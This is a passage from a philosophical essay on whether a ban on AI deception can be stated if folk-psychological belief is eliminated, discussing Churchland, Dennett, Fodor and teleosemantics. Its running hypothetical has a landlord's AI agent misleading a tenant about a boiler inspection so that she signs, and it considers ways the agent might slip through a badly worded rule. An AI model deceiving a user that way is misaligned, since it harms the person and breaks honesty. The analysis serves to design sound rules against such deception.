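The rule forbids the false lesson, which raises the misfit from 3 to 53, but it allows the reply about the engineer. The tenant has a good map, since she has always known that reading a meter is different from inspecting a boiler, but she has put one visit in the wrong place on it.

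Isaac suggests that Churchland's arguments fit better with judging a map by how well it works in practice. The agent could then ask how often the tenant's expectations come true. The reply would count as harmful if the boiler broke down and surprised her. If the boiler was sound and nobody ever asked for the certificate, the reply would count as harmless, even though she would still have been wrong about the inspection.

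A more direct fix is to forbid the agent to make a person put something in the wrong place on her map. But the review *Plato's Camera*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, casts doubt on whether Churchland's theory has room for what the tenant has learned. The theory describes slowly learned maps of the world's general structure and passing activity within them. In the review's example, a woman walking her dog meets a colleague and learns which house the colleague lives in. That knowledge is too specific to be part of the maps and lasts too long to be passing activity. The reviewers think it requires a lasting link between places on several maps, which would be a separate structure with parts, much like a sentence.

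The tenant stays mistaken about one particular boiler until she signs, which seems to require the same kind of link. The link would be separate from her other information, would help cause her to sign, and would be wrong because nobody inspected the boiler. Churchland could insist that a link between maps isn't a propositional attitude, but this one would have most of the features that Ramsey, Stich and Garon attributed to beliefs.

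### Which domain, and what happens to teaching

How well a map fits also depends on what it is meant to represent. Two patches that reflect the same light can look different against different backgrounds. If the viewer's colour map is meant to represent light, it is wrong here, but if it is meant to represent surfaces, the adjustment for background may help her recognise them. *Prospects for Naturalizing Color* (2022), which defends Churchland's general approach, treats this sensitivity to context as a complication for his claim that colours are objectively real.

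Each person also has many maps, and a single remark can improve one and worsen another. If the rule covers only the total change, the agent can make up for misleading the tenant about boilers by teaching her some tenancy law, but if it forbids worsening any map at all, the agent can hardly say anything.

Teachers have a similar problem. A useful map leaves things out, and the map-fit rule doesn't require every detail. The review *Paul M. Churchland* (2013) opens with Borges's story of an empire whose mapmakers pursued perfection until their maps became absurdly large. A pupil who knows nothing about the solar system gets a better map by learning that the planets move in circles. But the same lesson could worsen the map of a classmate who has already learned that the orbits are slightly oval, in which case the rule would allow the lesson for her and forbid it for him.

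The drafter could instead judge the fit at the end of the course. That would help the teacher, but it would also let the agent mislead the tenant and correct her after she has signed. The ordinary ban on deception handles the classroom better, because a teacher who says "roughly in circles" needn't give anyone a false belief, though the simplified diagram may distort the second pupil's map.

### What each repair costs

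The fictional ban is meant to forbid the same acts as the ordinary one, but the map-fit rule draws the line elsewhere.

| Act | Ordinary ban, or the same ban inside the fiction | Map-fit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the tenant "An engineer came last week" | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Teaching her that meter readers check boilers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Distorting her map with a drug | Allowed, on Mahon's definition | Forbidden |
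| Saying "roughly in circles" to the pupil who knows about ovals | Allowed | Forbidden if it worsens his map |

The fiction gets these results by adopting the whole folk concept of belief, including disputes such as whether preventing a true belief counts as deceiving. It also requires the agent to work out what each person would believe after each possible reply, which the agent's neural model didn't do. The map-fit rule doesn't require that work and also covers drugs, but it allows the reply that made a new rule seem necessary. To forbid that reply, the drafter has to add something about where the tenant places this boiler, and then explain how that differs from what she believes about it.

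## Dennett's view that beliefs are patterns seen from the intentional stance

An eliminativist who thinks a belief has to be a separate item in the brain will resist putting the tenant's belief back into the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that having beliefs requires much less. In his view, a person has beliefs if we can reliably predict what she does by treating her as someone who has them.

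### Three ways to predict something

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting a system, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the system is made of and what is acting on it, and then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when he predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. But predicting what the clock will do when it is filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance.

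Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a system treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett's main rule for attributing beliefs is to assume that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available.

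A false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. In Dennett's example, a man wrongly believes something because he rightly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. The tenant's history is similar. She rightly believes that she asked about an inspection, that the agent has the records and that it answered by mentioning an engineer. Anyone who knows this can predict that she will stop asking and sign.

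For Dennett, to believe a proposition is just to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He denies that this makes a lectern a believer, even though one could "predict" that it will stay where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. That story adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put.

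Dennett accepts that even a thermostat can have about half a dozen very thin beliefs, such as that the boiler is on. The same device could control the water level in a tank, so not much makes its states about heat. The tenant has so many connections to her surroundings that hardly any other interpretation of her would work. Dennett sees only a difference of degree between the two, so a man who holds a match under a thermostat does, in a very thin sense, give it a false belief, though a ban on deceiving people would not cover what he does.

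### The Martians and the share order

Dennett uses a thought experiment to answer an objection from Robert Nozick. In it, Martians know so much physics that they can predict people's behavior particle by particle. They see Wall Street as moving particles rather than brokers and bids, and they can calculate days ahead which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. They therefore don't need the intentional stance. Nozick worried that people would then count as believers only in the eyes of observers with limited intellects.

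Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he or countless other people could have placed the order with countless other movements, without changing what the market did next. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

The landlord's agent is much like a Martian, except that it predicts nerves rather than particles. Its model predicts that "An engineer came last week" leads to a signature. So does the same sentence in an email, which reaches her through her eyes instead of her ears, and so does "Someone was round on Tuesday." All of these replies would leave her believing that someone had inspected the boiler. The agent could correctly predict the effect of each reply without recording this common feature, but a ban on deception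 uses it to sort replies.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate every turn of the journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. The Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian. A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could have predicted the Earthling's prediction too. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian still couldn't explain how someone with so little information had predicted correctly.

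The Martians therefore lack an explanation, but their predictions are just as accurate without it. This matters for the agent because missing the pattern will never make its predictions fail, so it won't discover the pattern by correcting its errors.

Dennett has a more hopeful argument, which is that by entering a contest, the Martian already treats his opponent as someone with beliefs. Dennett thinks that any being that observes, theorises and communicates must take the intentional stance towards itself, so the Martians must have the concept of belief, even if they may fail to apply it to humans. If that is right, the agent already has the concept that the ban needs. But the claim that such a being must take the stance seems the weakest step in the argument, because an agent might exchange messages simply by forecasting what others will output, as it forecasts signatures. Dennett says he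 can't see why anyone would call beings intelligent if they had no use for communicating or predicting, but a ban has to work on the landlord's agent whether or not people call it intelligent.

### When a pattern is real

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test for whether a pattern is real. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black bars with a few stray dots at the edges. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions takes fewer. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full record, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. If noise adds so many exceptions that the description is no longer shorter, the bars are no longer there, even if the program that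 printed the picture started with them.

The test might work like this for the tenant, with invented numbers. Someone records 64 yes-or-no facts about what she does in the month after the reply, such as whether she asks for the certificate and whether she tells her brother that the boiler has been checked. The full record takes 64 bits. Suppose it takes 20 bits to state an attribution and the number of exceptions to it. Each exception then takes another 6 bits, enough to pick out one fact among 64.

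| Description | Facts it gets wrong | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0 | 64 |
| She believes that someone inspected the boiler | 3 | 20 + 18 = 38 |
| She is undecided | 9 | 20 + 54 = 74 |
| She believes that nobody inspected it | 24 | 20 + 144 = 164 |

The first attribution is the only one shorter than the full record, and it makes the fewest mistakes. So she believes that someone inspected the boiler, and her belief is false because nobody did.

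The table slightly overstates folk psychology's advantage, because the short description works only for a reader who already knows the principles by which people with that belief behave. A fair count would include those principles. But an interpreter states them once and then uses them for every tenant, so they add little length per person. The difference in length is also far larger when the full record is physical. Dennett points out that you can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, but it is hopeless to work this out by tracing photons to his eyes and signals along his nerves.

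The test still excludes demons, even though a villager who said that a possessed neighbour would have another fit was probably right quite often. "She has fits, and they recur" predicts just as much in fewer words, so the demon only makes the description longer. Removing the belief from the description of the tenant, however, would lose most of the predictions.

The test also doesn't depend on how brains store information. Dennett separates the claim that belief talk picks out a pattern in what people do from the claim that the brain contains a matching pattern of sentence-like states. He expected some loose version of the second claim to prove correct, but he thought the first was already beyond doubt. If human memory works like the networks that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built, that would be evidence against the second claim but not the first. Philosophers who think that beliefs must be inner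 states with causal roles will object that Dennett is describing something other than belief.

### What the ban then forbids

On Dennett's view, a ban on deception forbids something like intentionally putting a person in a state whose effects one can best predict by attributing a false belief to her. The reply about the engineer does this to the tenant, so the ban forbids it. The eliminativist's argument fails at its second step, because the tenant does have a false belief.

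Dennett uses an example to explain how the agent could cause a pattern, or a pattern could cause a signature, which may seem odd. A restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. He thinks that finding such differences, which one can test by varying one thing at a time, is finding a cause.

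The intentional stance also lets an interpreter distinguish giving a person evidence from simply altering her brain, a distinction the agent's neural model lacked. The interpreter asks what the tenant ought to believe given what she has seen and heard. After the reply, a reasonable person in her position would think that someone had inspected the boiler. If the agent had drugged her instead, nothing she had seen or heard would support the belief. A drafter who agrees with Mahon that drugging someone isn't deceiving her can therefore limit the rule to false beliefs that come from apparent evidence.

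The agent's intention is harder to establish. Dennett would attribute it in the same way, by asking what best predicts the agent's behavior. One interpreter might say that the agent wants the tenant to believe in the inspection so that she will sign, while another might say that it wants the signature and has found a sentence that gets it. If both interpretations predict the agent's replies equally well, it isn't clear that it intended her to believe anything.

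### Two interpreters with equally good records

Dennett accepts that this kind of tie can happen with people too. In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and each expects to make some mistakes. In one case, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his error as one of the mistakes he expected, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If their records are equally good over the long run, Dennett thinks that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what she believed.

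Donald Davidson, who also ties beliefs to interpretation, is less worried about this. He compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. If he is right, the ban on deception is safe, because rival interpretations would give the same verdict on whether someone deceived, just as either scale can be used to tell whether pipes will freeze. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because Brown and Jones, using rival interpretations, would sometimes place different bets.

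Suppose Brown says the tenant believes someone inspected the boiler. Jones says the tenant has no view about the inspection and just likes landlords who send engineers. Both predict that she will sign, but Brown expects her to be angry when she hears about the meter, and Jones expects her not to mind. If neither interpretation were better overall, it would be neither true nor false that the agent had deceived her.

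This probably happens less often than the example suggests. Jones has to explain why she asked about an inspection, and Dennett allows that an interpretation can be plainly wrong if defending it takes ever stranger stories. In *True Believers* he calls the problem practically negligible for humans. He borrows John McCarthy's comparison with a coded message, which is less likely to have two unrelated solutions the longer it is, and a person's whole life is like a long message. Small disagreements will remain, such as whether the tenant's credence is 0.9 or 0.85, but they make no difference to whether the agent misled her.

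If the agent could choose among interpretations that really tie for best, it could still escape the ban by picking one on which its reply causes no false belief. The drafter could prevent this by forbidding any reply that causes a false belief on at least one of the best interpretations. That would rule out some harmless replies, which seems acceptable.

### An agent with nothing to gain from the shorter description

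Churchland expects neuroscience to find a much better pattern than folk psychology. Dennett replies that a detailed enough neural description is bound to predict more of what folk psychology treats as noise, but may be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use. This is a good reply for humans, but it doesn't apply to an agent that can easily run the neural model.

The compressibility test holds up better because it doesn't depend on the observer's resources. A file full of repeated text is still compressible when storage is unlimited. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly. In principle, roughly 10 trillion cells could be arranged to work as a computer that plays chess. An observer with unlimited patience could calculate every cell and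 never know that a chess game was in progress. The game would still exist, and "it will probably take the queen" would be a much shorter description than the state of the cells.

The agent's ability creates a problem with the wording of the ban. Dennett says in a footnote that physical predictions trump intentional ones. If the ban applies only when attributing a false belief to the tenant is the best way to predict her, the agent can answer that modelling her neurons always predicts her better, so the ban never applies. The rule has to compare interpretations with one another and count her as having the beliefs that the best interpretation would include, even if the agent has a more accurate method that doesn't use beliefs.

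With that correction, the ban concerns a fact about the tenant that the agent's abilities don't remove. The agent may not be able to find that fact, since a pattern can be real without anyone having noticed it. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account involves, and proposes a stricter test. On this test, a physical system properly has a pattern only if a short program can compute the interpretation from the system's state. If the tenant's beliefs passed, the agent could in principle run such a program on its own neural forecast and read off what she would believe. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks come to contain anything that makes this easy.

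### Belief talk as a practice

Dennett treats belief talk mainly as a way of predicting people. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, thinks this gets the priorities wrong. She compares folk psychology to chess. Learning to play makes a person much better at predicting other players, but only because they have all learned to follow the same rules. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, the other player tells him that he can't do that instead of revising her theory of him.

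People treat each other's beliefs in much the same way. They share norms about what to believe on given evidence, and someone who ignores these norms will be asked "How could you believe that?" and have to explain himself or change his mind. McGeer argues that people can predict each other largely because they have learned to follow these norms. Zawidzki similarly describes concepts of mental states as tools that make people "more predictable cognitive objects".

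McGeer points out that people understand each other far better than they understand squirrels, though human behaviour is much more complicated. She admits that language must account for some of this. Her more telling example is that autistic people often find it hard to understand non-autistic people, who also have trouble understanding them. That is surprising if non-autistic people simply have a working mind detector, but less so if each group has trouble with people who don't follow its norms.

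On this view, the ban on deception belongs to the same practice as asking for and giving reasons, and the agent takes part in that practice whenever it answers a question. If it lets the tenant think someone has inspected the boiler, she can later complain, and the agent can't defend itself by saying that its model has no variable for what she believed. The way it predicts people doesn't exempt it from the rules, just as a chess computer that predicted its opponent's moves from brain scans would still have to follow the rules of chess.

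The comparison fits some beliefs better than others. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* contrasts George, a conspiracy theorist, with Sally, who has left her marble in a basket. If George admitted to an outsider that the theory was false, his friends would probably accuse him of disloyalty. If Sally looked for her marble in the box instead, people would conclude that they had been wrong about what she believed. The tenant's belief is more like Sally's. Her brother might still ask how she knows, but nobody would call her disloyal if she asked for the certificate after all. So the ordinary factual beliefs that a ban on deception mostly protects are the ones people regulate least.

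Another question is whether a practice could shape minds without anyone first reading them. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* doubts that it could, unless minds are nothing more than dispositions to behave. It is hard to see how the brother could correct the tenant's belief about the boiler without first working out what the tenant believed.

Eliminativists have a more direct reply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Churchland points out that folk theories often do much more than explain and predict, yet the things they mention may still turn out not to exist. The encyclopedia adds that cherubs presumably aren't part of any scientific theory either, and that this is no reason to think there might be some. Trial by ordeal was a working practice based on a false assumption. Medieval courts made suspects carry hot iron and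 judged them by how the burns healed, supposedly because God would protect the innocent. The courts had rules that people could follow or break, and the verdicts had real consequences, but the burns were still no guide to guilt. Similarly, McGeer's view might keep the ban in force without showing that the ban protects the tenant from anything.

Unlike the ordeal, though, belief talk can become more accurate by changing the people it describes. Holding more trials could not make an innocent person's skin heal faster, but people who must constantly answer for what they say they believe may come to act more as folk psychology predicts. By Dennett's test, that would make the pattern of belief more real. An eliminativist can accept this and still say that "belief" means a separate inner state that causes behavior, and that training people to behave predictably doesn't create such a state in them.

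## The realist view that beliefs are states with a causal role

Realists about belief can agree with the eliminativist that "belief" means an inner state that causes behaviour, because they think people have such states. On their view, the tenant signed because something in her head came to represent the boiler as inspected.

### Fodor's argument from success

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, argued that folk psychology works too well to be badly wrong. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he imagines a stranger who phones from Arizona and asks him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and names his flight, and the stranger can predict where Fodor will be several days later. Neither knows anything about the other's brain. They rely on the principle that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

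Dennett and Fodor both start from the success of folk psychology's predictions. Dennett holds that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs, while Fodor treats the success as evidence of inner states that explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Fodor's argument an inference to the best explanation. In *Jerry Fodor's Psychosemantics*, Stich grants that the burden is on the critics to show that no respectable science could include states that have contents, cause things and behave roughly as folk psychology says.

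Eliminativists reply that false theories have also predicted well. One of Churchland's examples of mistaken common sense is the idea that a moving object soon stops when nothing pushes it, which correctly predicts that a cart will stop. Chemists could even use phlogiston theory to recover a metal that had burned to a powder. They thought that the metal had lost its phlogiston in burning and that charcoal was rich in phlogiston, so heating the powder with charcoal should restore the metal. This works, but only because the charcoal removes oxygen from the powder.

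This reply shows that success doesn't guarantee that a theory's entities exist. But the chemists were right that the charcoal made a difference, and something similar holds for belief. Researchers can vary what smokers believe about a cigarette separately from what is in it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that believing one is getting nicotine affects cravings more than actually getting it. So some state of the smokers changes with what they take the cigarette to be and has effects of its own. An eliminativist can accept this and deny that the state is a belief, so a realist has to say more about the state.

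### Beliefs as inner sentences

Fodor answered that people think in an inner code, which he called the language of thought. In the example from *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, believing that Clinton is a Democrat means standing in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. Philosophers often describe this as having the sentence in one's "belief box". Before the agent replied, the tenant presumably hoped that someone had inspected the boiler. On Fodor's view, the sentence was then in her hope box, and the reply put it in her belief box too. The boxes stand for ways of using a sentence and needn't be places in the brain.

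It may seem odd that a meaning could move someone's hand. Fodor's solution, as Bogdan explains in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche*, is that an inner sentence has a form that mirrors its meaning, and this form causes the movement. Similarly, a pocket calculator's circuits respond only to voltages, but it adds correctly because its designers made the voltages correspond to numbers.

Inner sentences would also have reusable parts, which would explain why anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger. And they could provide the separate beliefs that folk psychology requires and that Ramsey, Stich and Garon couldn't find in their networks.

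### Evidence from sorting cards, telling lies and hiding nuts

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Against dispositionalism* (2017) uses experiments to defend a view of this kind against dispositionalists, who think that believing something is just being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways.

In one experiment, some people had to pick the spades and clubs out of a deck, and others had to pick the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, but the second group was slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to the structure of people's beliefs about the task. The second group's inner instruction contained two negations, so they had to translate each card before sorting it. A dispositionalist who says that the second group was disposed to sort slowly is only restating the result.

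Another experiment suggests that people draw simple inferences without noticing. Participants read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", then researchers flashed a 3 too briefly for them to see it consciously. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 didn't make them quicker to respond to a 3. The inference runs only from the 3 to the 8, whereas a simple association between the two numbers might have worked in both directions.

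Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also use research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell others that a very dull task was fun. Those paid $1 later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, but $1 didn't. The people paid $1 had to square the lie with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that the task really was fun.

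In related experiments, people rank a set of items and then choose between two that they ranked about equally. When they rank the items again, the chosen one tends to move up, and the effect is larger in amnesiacs who can't form new explicit memories. Some movement would appear even if choosing changed nothing, because the first ranking is imprecise and the choice partly reveals what the person already preferred.

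Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, look for a language of thought in places where spoken language has little influence. They list six features that tend to occur together:

- separate parts
- parts that stay the same in different roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"
- predicates applied to subjects
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
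- use in automatic inference
- abstract content

Some of their evidence comes from vision. People following several moving objects on a screen can keep track of an object after forgetting its colour, and they sometimes attribute one object's features to another. This suggests that the mind stores an object and its features as separate pieces.

They also discuss a test of reasoning by elimination. An experimenter hides one reward in each of two pairs of cups and shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of containing one. In a modified version of the test, an African grey parrot named Griffin found the hidden cashew on nearly every trial, compared with the third of trials expected from guessing, and did better than five-year-old children.

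Griffin's success is good evidence that a mind can combine thoughts logically without much language, but it is only indirect evidence about how the tenant stores her belief about the boiler. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that minds may use many formats, including some like those of neural networks, and that a neural network might implement a language of thought. Critics suspect that talk of inner sentences is just a useful summary of processes that only roughly fit it.

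Someone drafting a ban on deception should also be careful about letting cognitive science decide what counts as a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that any view like theirs "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what. For example, they see some reason to think that people automatically accept a claim when they come across it, even if they consciously reject it. If so, the agent might briefly give the tenant a false belief by saying, "The last tenant claimed that someone had inspected the boiler, but nobody has." This wouldn't be deception, since the agent doesn't intend her to believe the claim, but a rule against causing false beliefs would forbid it.

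### A folk psychology that asks little of the brain

Other realists think folk psychology doesn't depend on inner sentences. Terence Horgan and George Graham, and separately Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, argue that it makes few claims about how brains work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an "austere" reading of folk psychology, on which eliminativism is possible but unlikely.

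If neuroscientists proved that the tenant has no inner sentences, her brother would still say that she thought someone had inspected the boiler. He wouldn't have to take anything back, since he never mentioned inner sentences. He is committed to roughly the claim that the reply put her in some state that, together with her wish for a warm flat, led her to sign. Almost any plausible neuroscience will allow for such a state. He would have to reconsider if someone had been moving her limbs by radio, but nobody expects to discover that.

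Ramsey, Stich and Garon would object that folk psychology includes more than this, because people assume there is a fact about which of his beliefs Clouseau relied on. People do talk that way, but if they learned that such questions sometimes have no answer, most would probably give up that assumption before they stopped thinking that Clouseau had beliefs. The modest version of folk psychology is enough for the ban on deception.

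### From neural states to beliefs

The agent can predict everything the tenant does without representing any beliefs, which may seem strange if beliefs are real. Realists explain this by pointing out that many different neural states can realise the same belief. Fodor thought that brain states realise mental states but that mental states don't reduce to them (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*).

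Temperature is a simpler example. Countless arrangements of air molecules give a room the same temperature. A model that tracked every molecule might have no variable called "temperature", but its variables would determine the temperature, and anyone who knew the formula could calculate it.

For the tenant, let *p* be the proposition that someone has inspected the boiler. Let *n* be the complete state of her brain, and *h* her history and surroundings. A realist can then describe her credence as a function:

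*b*(*n*, *h*) = her credence that *p*

A function gives one value for each input, so *n* and *h* together determine what she believes, even if nobody has labelled any part of them "belief". Different combinations of *n* and *h* can give the same belief. The function needs *h* because her neurons alone don't determine whether she is thinking about this boiler or an identical one across town.

The table shows how *b* would have to behave, with invented chances of signing.

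| What happens | Chance that she signs | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| She has asked about the boiler but has no reply yet | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The agent says, "An engineer came last week" | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The agent sends the same sentence by email | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The landlord cuts the rent instead | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| She learns that the engineer only read the meter | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The spoken reply and the email produce different neural states, but *b* has to be the same for both. The rent cut makes her just as likely to sign as the reply does, but it must not change *b*, since it gives her no information about the boiler. So the ban forbids the reply and allows the rent cut. An agent that looks only at its forecast of whether she signs can't distinguish the reply from the rent cut.

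The function also has to describe something that affects what she does. If someone altered her brain just enough to bring *b* back to 0.4 without changing what she wants, she should go back to asking for the certificate.

This causal condition matters because functions are easy to come up with. There is also a function from neural states to whether medieval villagers would have called someone possessed, but it doesn't follow that there were demons. The realist claims that something in the tenant at least roughly fits the description of a belief.

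If that claim is right, the ban still refers to something, and the agent has to find *b*. The robot that had to stay off private roads could find roads on its new map but not their owners. The tenant's beliefs are partly like the roads and partly like their owners. Her neural state is in the agent's model, but it is about this boiler partly because of facts outside her head, so the agent also needs its record of which flat she asked about. It can then compare *b* with its record that nobody has inspected the boiler. Realists still have to explain what makes a brain state false.

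### When the function is complicated or gives no clear answer

Even if *b* exists, it might be far too complicated to use. A patch of 100 neurons, each either on or off, has about 10³⁰ possible states, so nobody could write *b* down as a list. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there is no hope of matching a given belief with one brain area or one kind of neural state. They conclude that psychology has to describe beliefs at the level of representations. That helps the agent only if it can work out the representations from the neural states. If it can't, the ban would still forbid the reply, but the agent would have no way of knowing that it did.

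The tenant's brother can estimate her credence after a short conversation. This gives some reason for optimism, because it would be surprising if her beliefs depended on her neurons in a completely irregular way. But he relies on what she says and does, and her beliefs could have a simple connection to her behaviour without having one to her neurons.

People's brains also differ. The brother may have the same belief as the tenant but store it in quite different connections, much as two computers can store the same letter in different file formats. If *n* includes each person's wiring, a single function can cover everybody, but that function must still account for the differences in wiring. An agent that had worked out how to read the tenant's beliefs from her neurons might have to start again with her brother.

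A more basic problem is that some people seem to half believe things. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing. In one of his cases, a mother says her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she tells her therapist she is worried. In another, someone gets an email saying a bridge will be closed, but drives towards it and remembers the email only when he gets there. It isn't clear whether the mother believes that her son smokes, or whether the driver believed on the way that the bridge was closed.

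In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel argues that realists like Fodor mistake "a cartoon sketch of the mind" for the real thing. On his view, a person believes something to the extent that she has the right pattern of dispositions. The mother has some of these dispositions and lacks others, and once we have described which ones she has, there is nothing more to find out about whether she believes it.

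Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the mother has two contradictory beliefs in separate stores, or fragments, and uses them on different occasions. David Lewis gave a real example from his own beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street and the railroad were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west, and he didn't notice the conflict. The driver, by contrast, had stored the information about the bridge but failed to retrieve it in time. These explanations are plausible, but a realist could easily invent a new fragment whenever someone behaved inconsistently. To avoid that, the realist needs independent evidence of how the person stores and retrieves the information.

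Suppose the tenant tells her brother that the boiler is fine but sleeps with the window open in January because she is afraid of fumes. If she has two fragments, *b* must also depend on her situation. It might be 0.9 when she talks to her brother and 0.3 at bedtime. The drafter would then have to decide which situations count. If the ban covered only the moment of signing, the agent could mislead her about the boiler after she had moved in. It would be safer to count a false belief in any situation where she might rely on it.

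If Schwitzgebel is right, there may be no exact value of *b* to find, and it may be partly true and partly false that the agent deceived her. The ban can still work with some borderline cases like this, just as a law against serving drunk customers still forbids serving someone who can't stand up. The original tenant asked a direct question, took the answer at face value and signed, so her case is not borderline.

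## The realist view that false belief is a failure of function

Realists say the reply about the engineer put the tenant's brain into a false state. They have to explain how a brain state can be false, since neurons only fire or stay silent, and neither looks like a mistake. Many use teleosemantics, the theory that what a state represents, and when it misrepresents, depends on its biological or learned function. Biologists already attribute functions to hearts and glands, so an eliminativist might also be able to use the theory to state a rule against misleading people that doesn't mention belief.

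### Why causes alone leave no room for error

Suppose a mental state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. On this theory, her state can mean "a cat is present" only if nothing but cats ever causes it. Since a fox has caused it, it must mean "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Anything else that seems to fool her becomes part of the meaning in the same way, so Joan can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because of the "or".

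The simple theory has the same problem with the tenant. Her state after the reply is usually caused by someone having inspected a boiler, but this time a remark about a meter reader caused it. On the simple theory, her state therefore means "someone inspected the boiler, or an agent mentioned a meter reader". That is true, so on this theory the agent hasn't misled her, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever mislead anyone.

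One could say instead that a state means whatever causes it in good conditions. But then one has to say which conditions are good without relying on the idea of a true belief. Functions offer a way to do this. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but pumping is its function because animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring. On this historical account, which most teleosemanticists accept, a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any.

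A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. If a researcher flicks a pellet past it, the frog snaps at that too, because the pellet causes the same state in its brain as a fly does. Frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors catch food, so one can say that the state means that food is there, and that this time it is false. The frog's eyes and tongue may be working perfectly, but the state can't help it catch food this time, as it helped its ancestors.

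### Which function fixes the content

Teleosemanticists disagree about which function matters. Fred Dretske started from indication. On his definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold, given the state. Nothing can indicate a condition that doesn't hold, so indication alone cannot account for error either. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

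Dretske saw a difficulty in some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lure them up to their deaths. This would be a natural case of error only if the magnets' function is to indicate such mud. If their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly. Dretske's answer was that a creature has states with a definite content only if it can keep learning new signs of the same thing, which the bacteria can't do. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement.

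Ruth Millikan explains what a representation means by how it is used. On her view, a producer passes the representation to a consumer, and it means whatever condition must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that helped its ancestors. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if many slaps are false alarms. In the frog, the consumer is the system that shoots out the tongue, and its job is to provide food. The frog's state therefore means that there is food, and it is false when the frog snaps at the pellet.

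Karen Neander looks instead at what the producing system responds to. A frog's eyes can't detect whether something is nutritious, so natural selection can't have favoured them for responding to nutrition. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, and that is what the state represents. On her theory, a frog that snaps at the pellet makes no error, since the pellet is small, dark and moving, but a frog with a damaged thalamus that snaps at the researcher's hand does misrepresent what is in front of it.

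Nicholas Shea's theory is broader. It applies to systems that reliably produce some outcome from a range of inputs, and that have kept producing it because of evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to survival. The system's internal parts must also correlate with things in the world, or mirror how those things are arranged, in a way the system can use. Shea doesn't require a neat division into producers and consumers, so his theory is easier to apply to densely connected brains.

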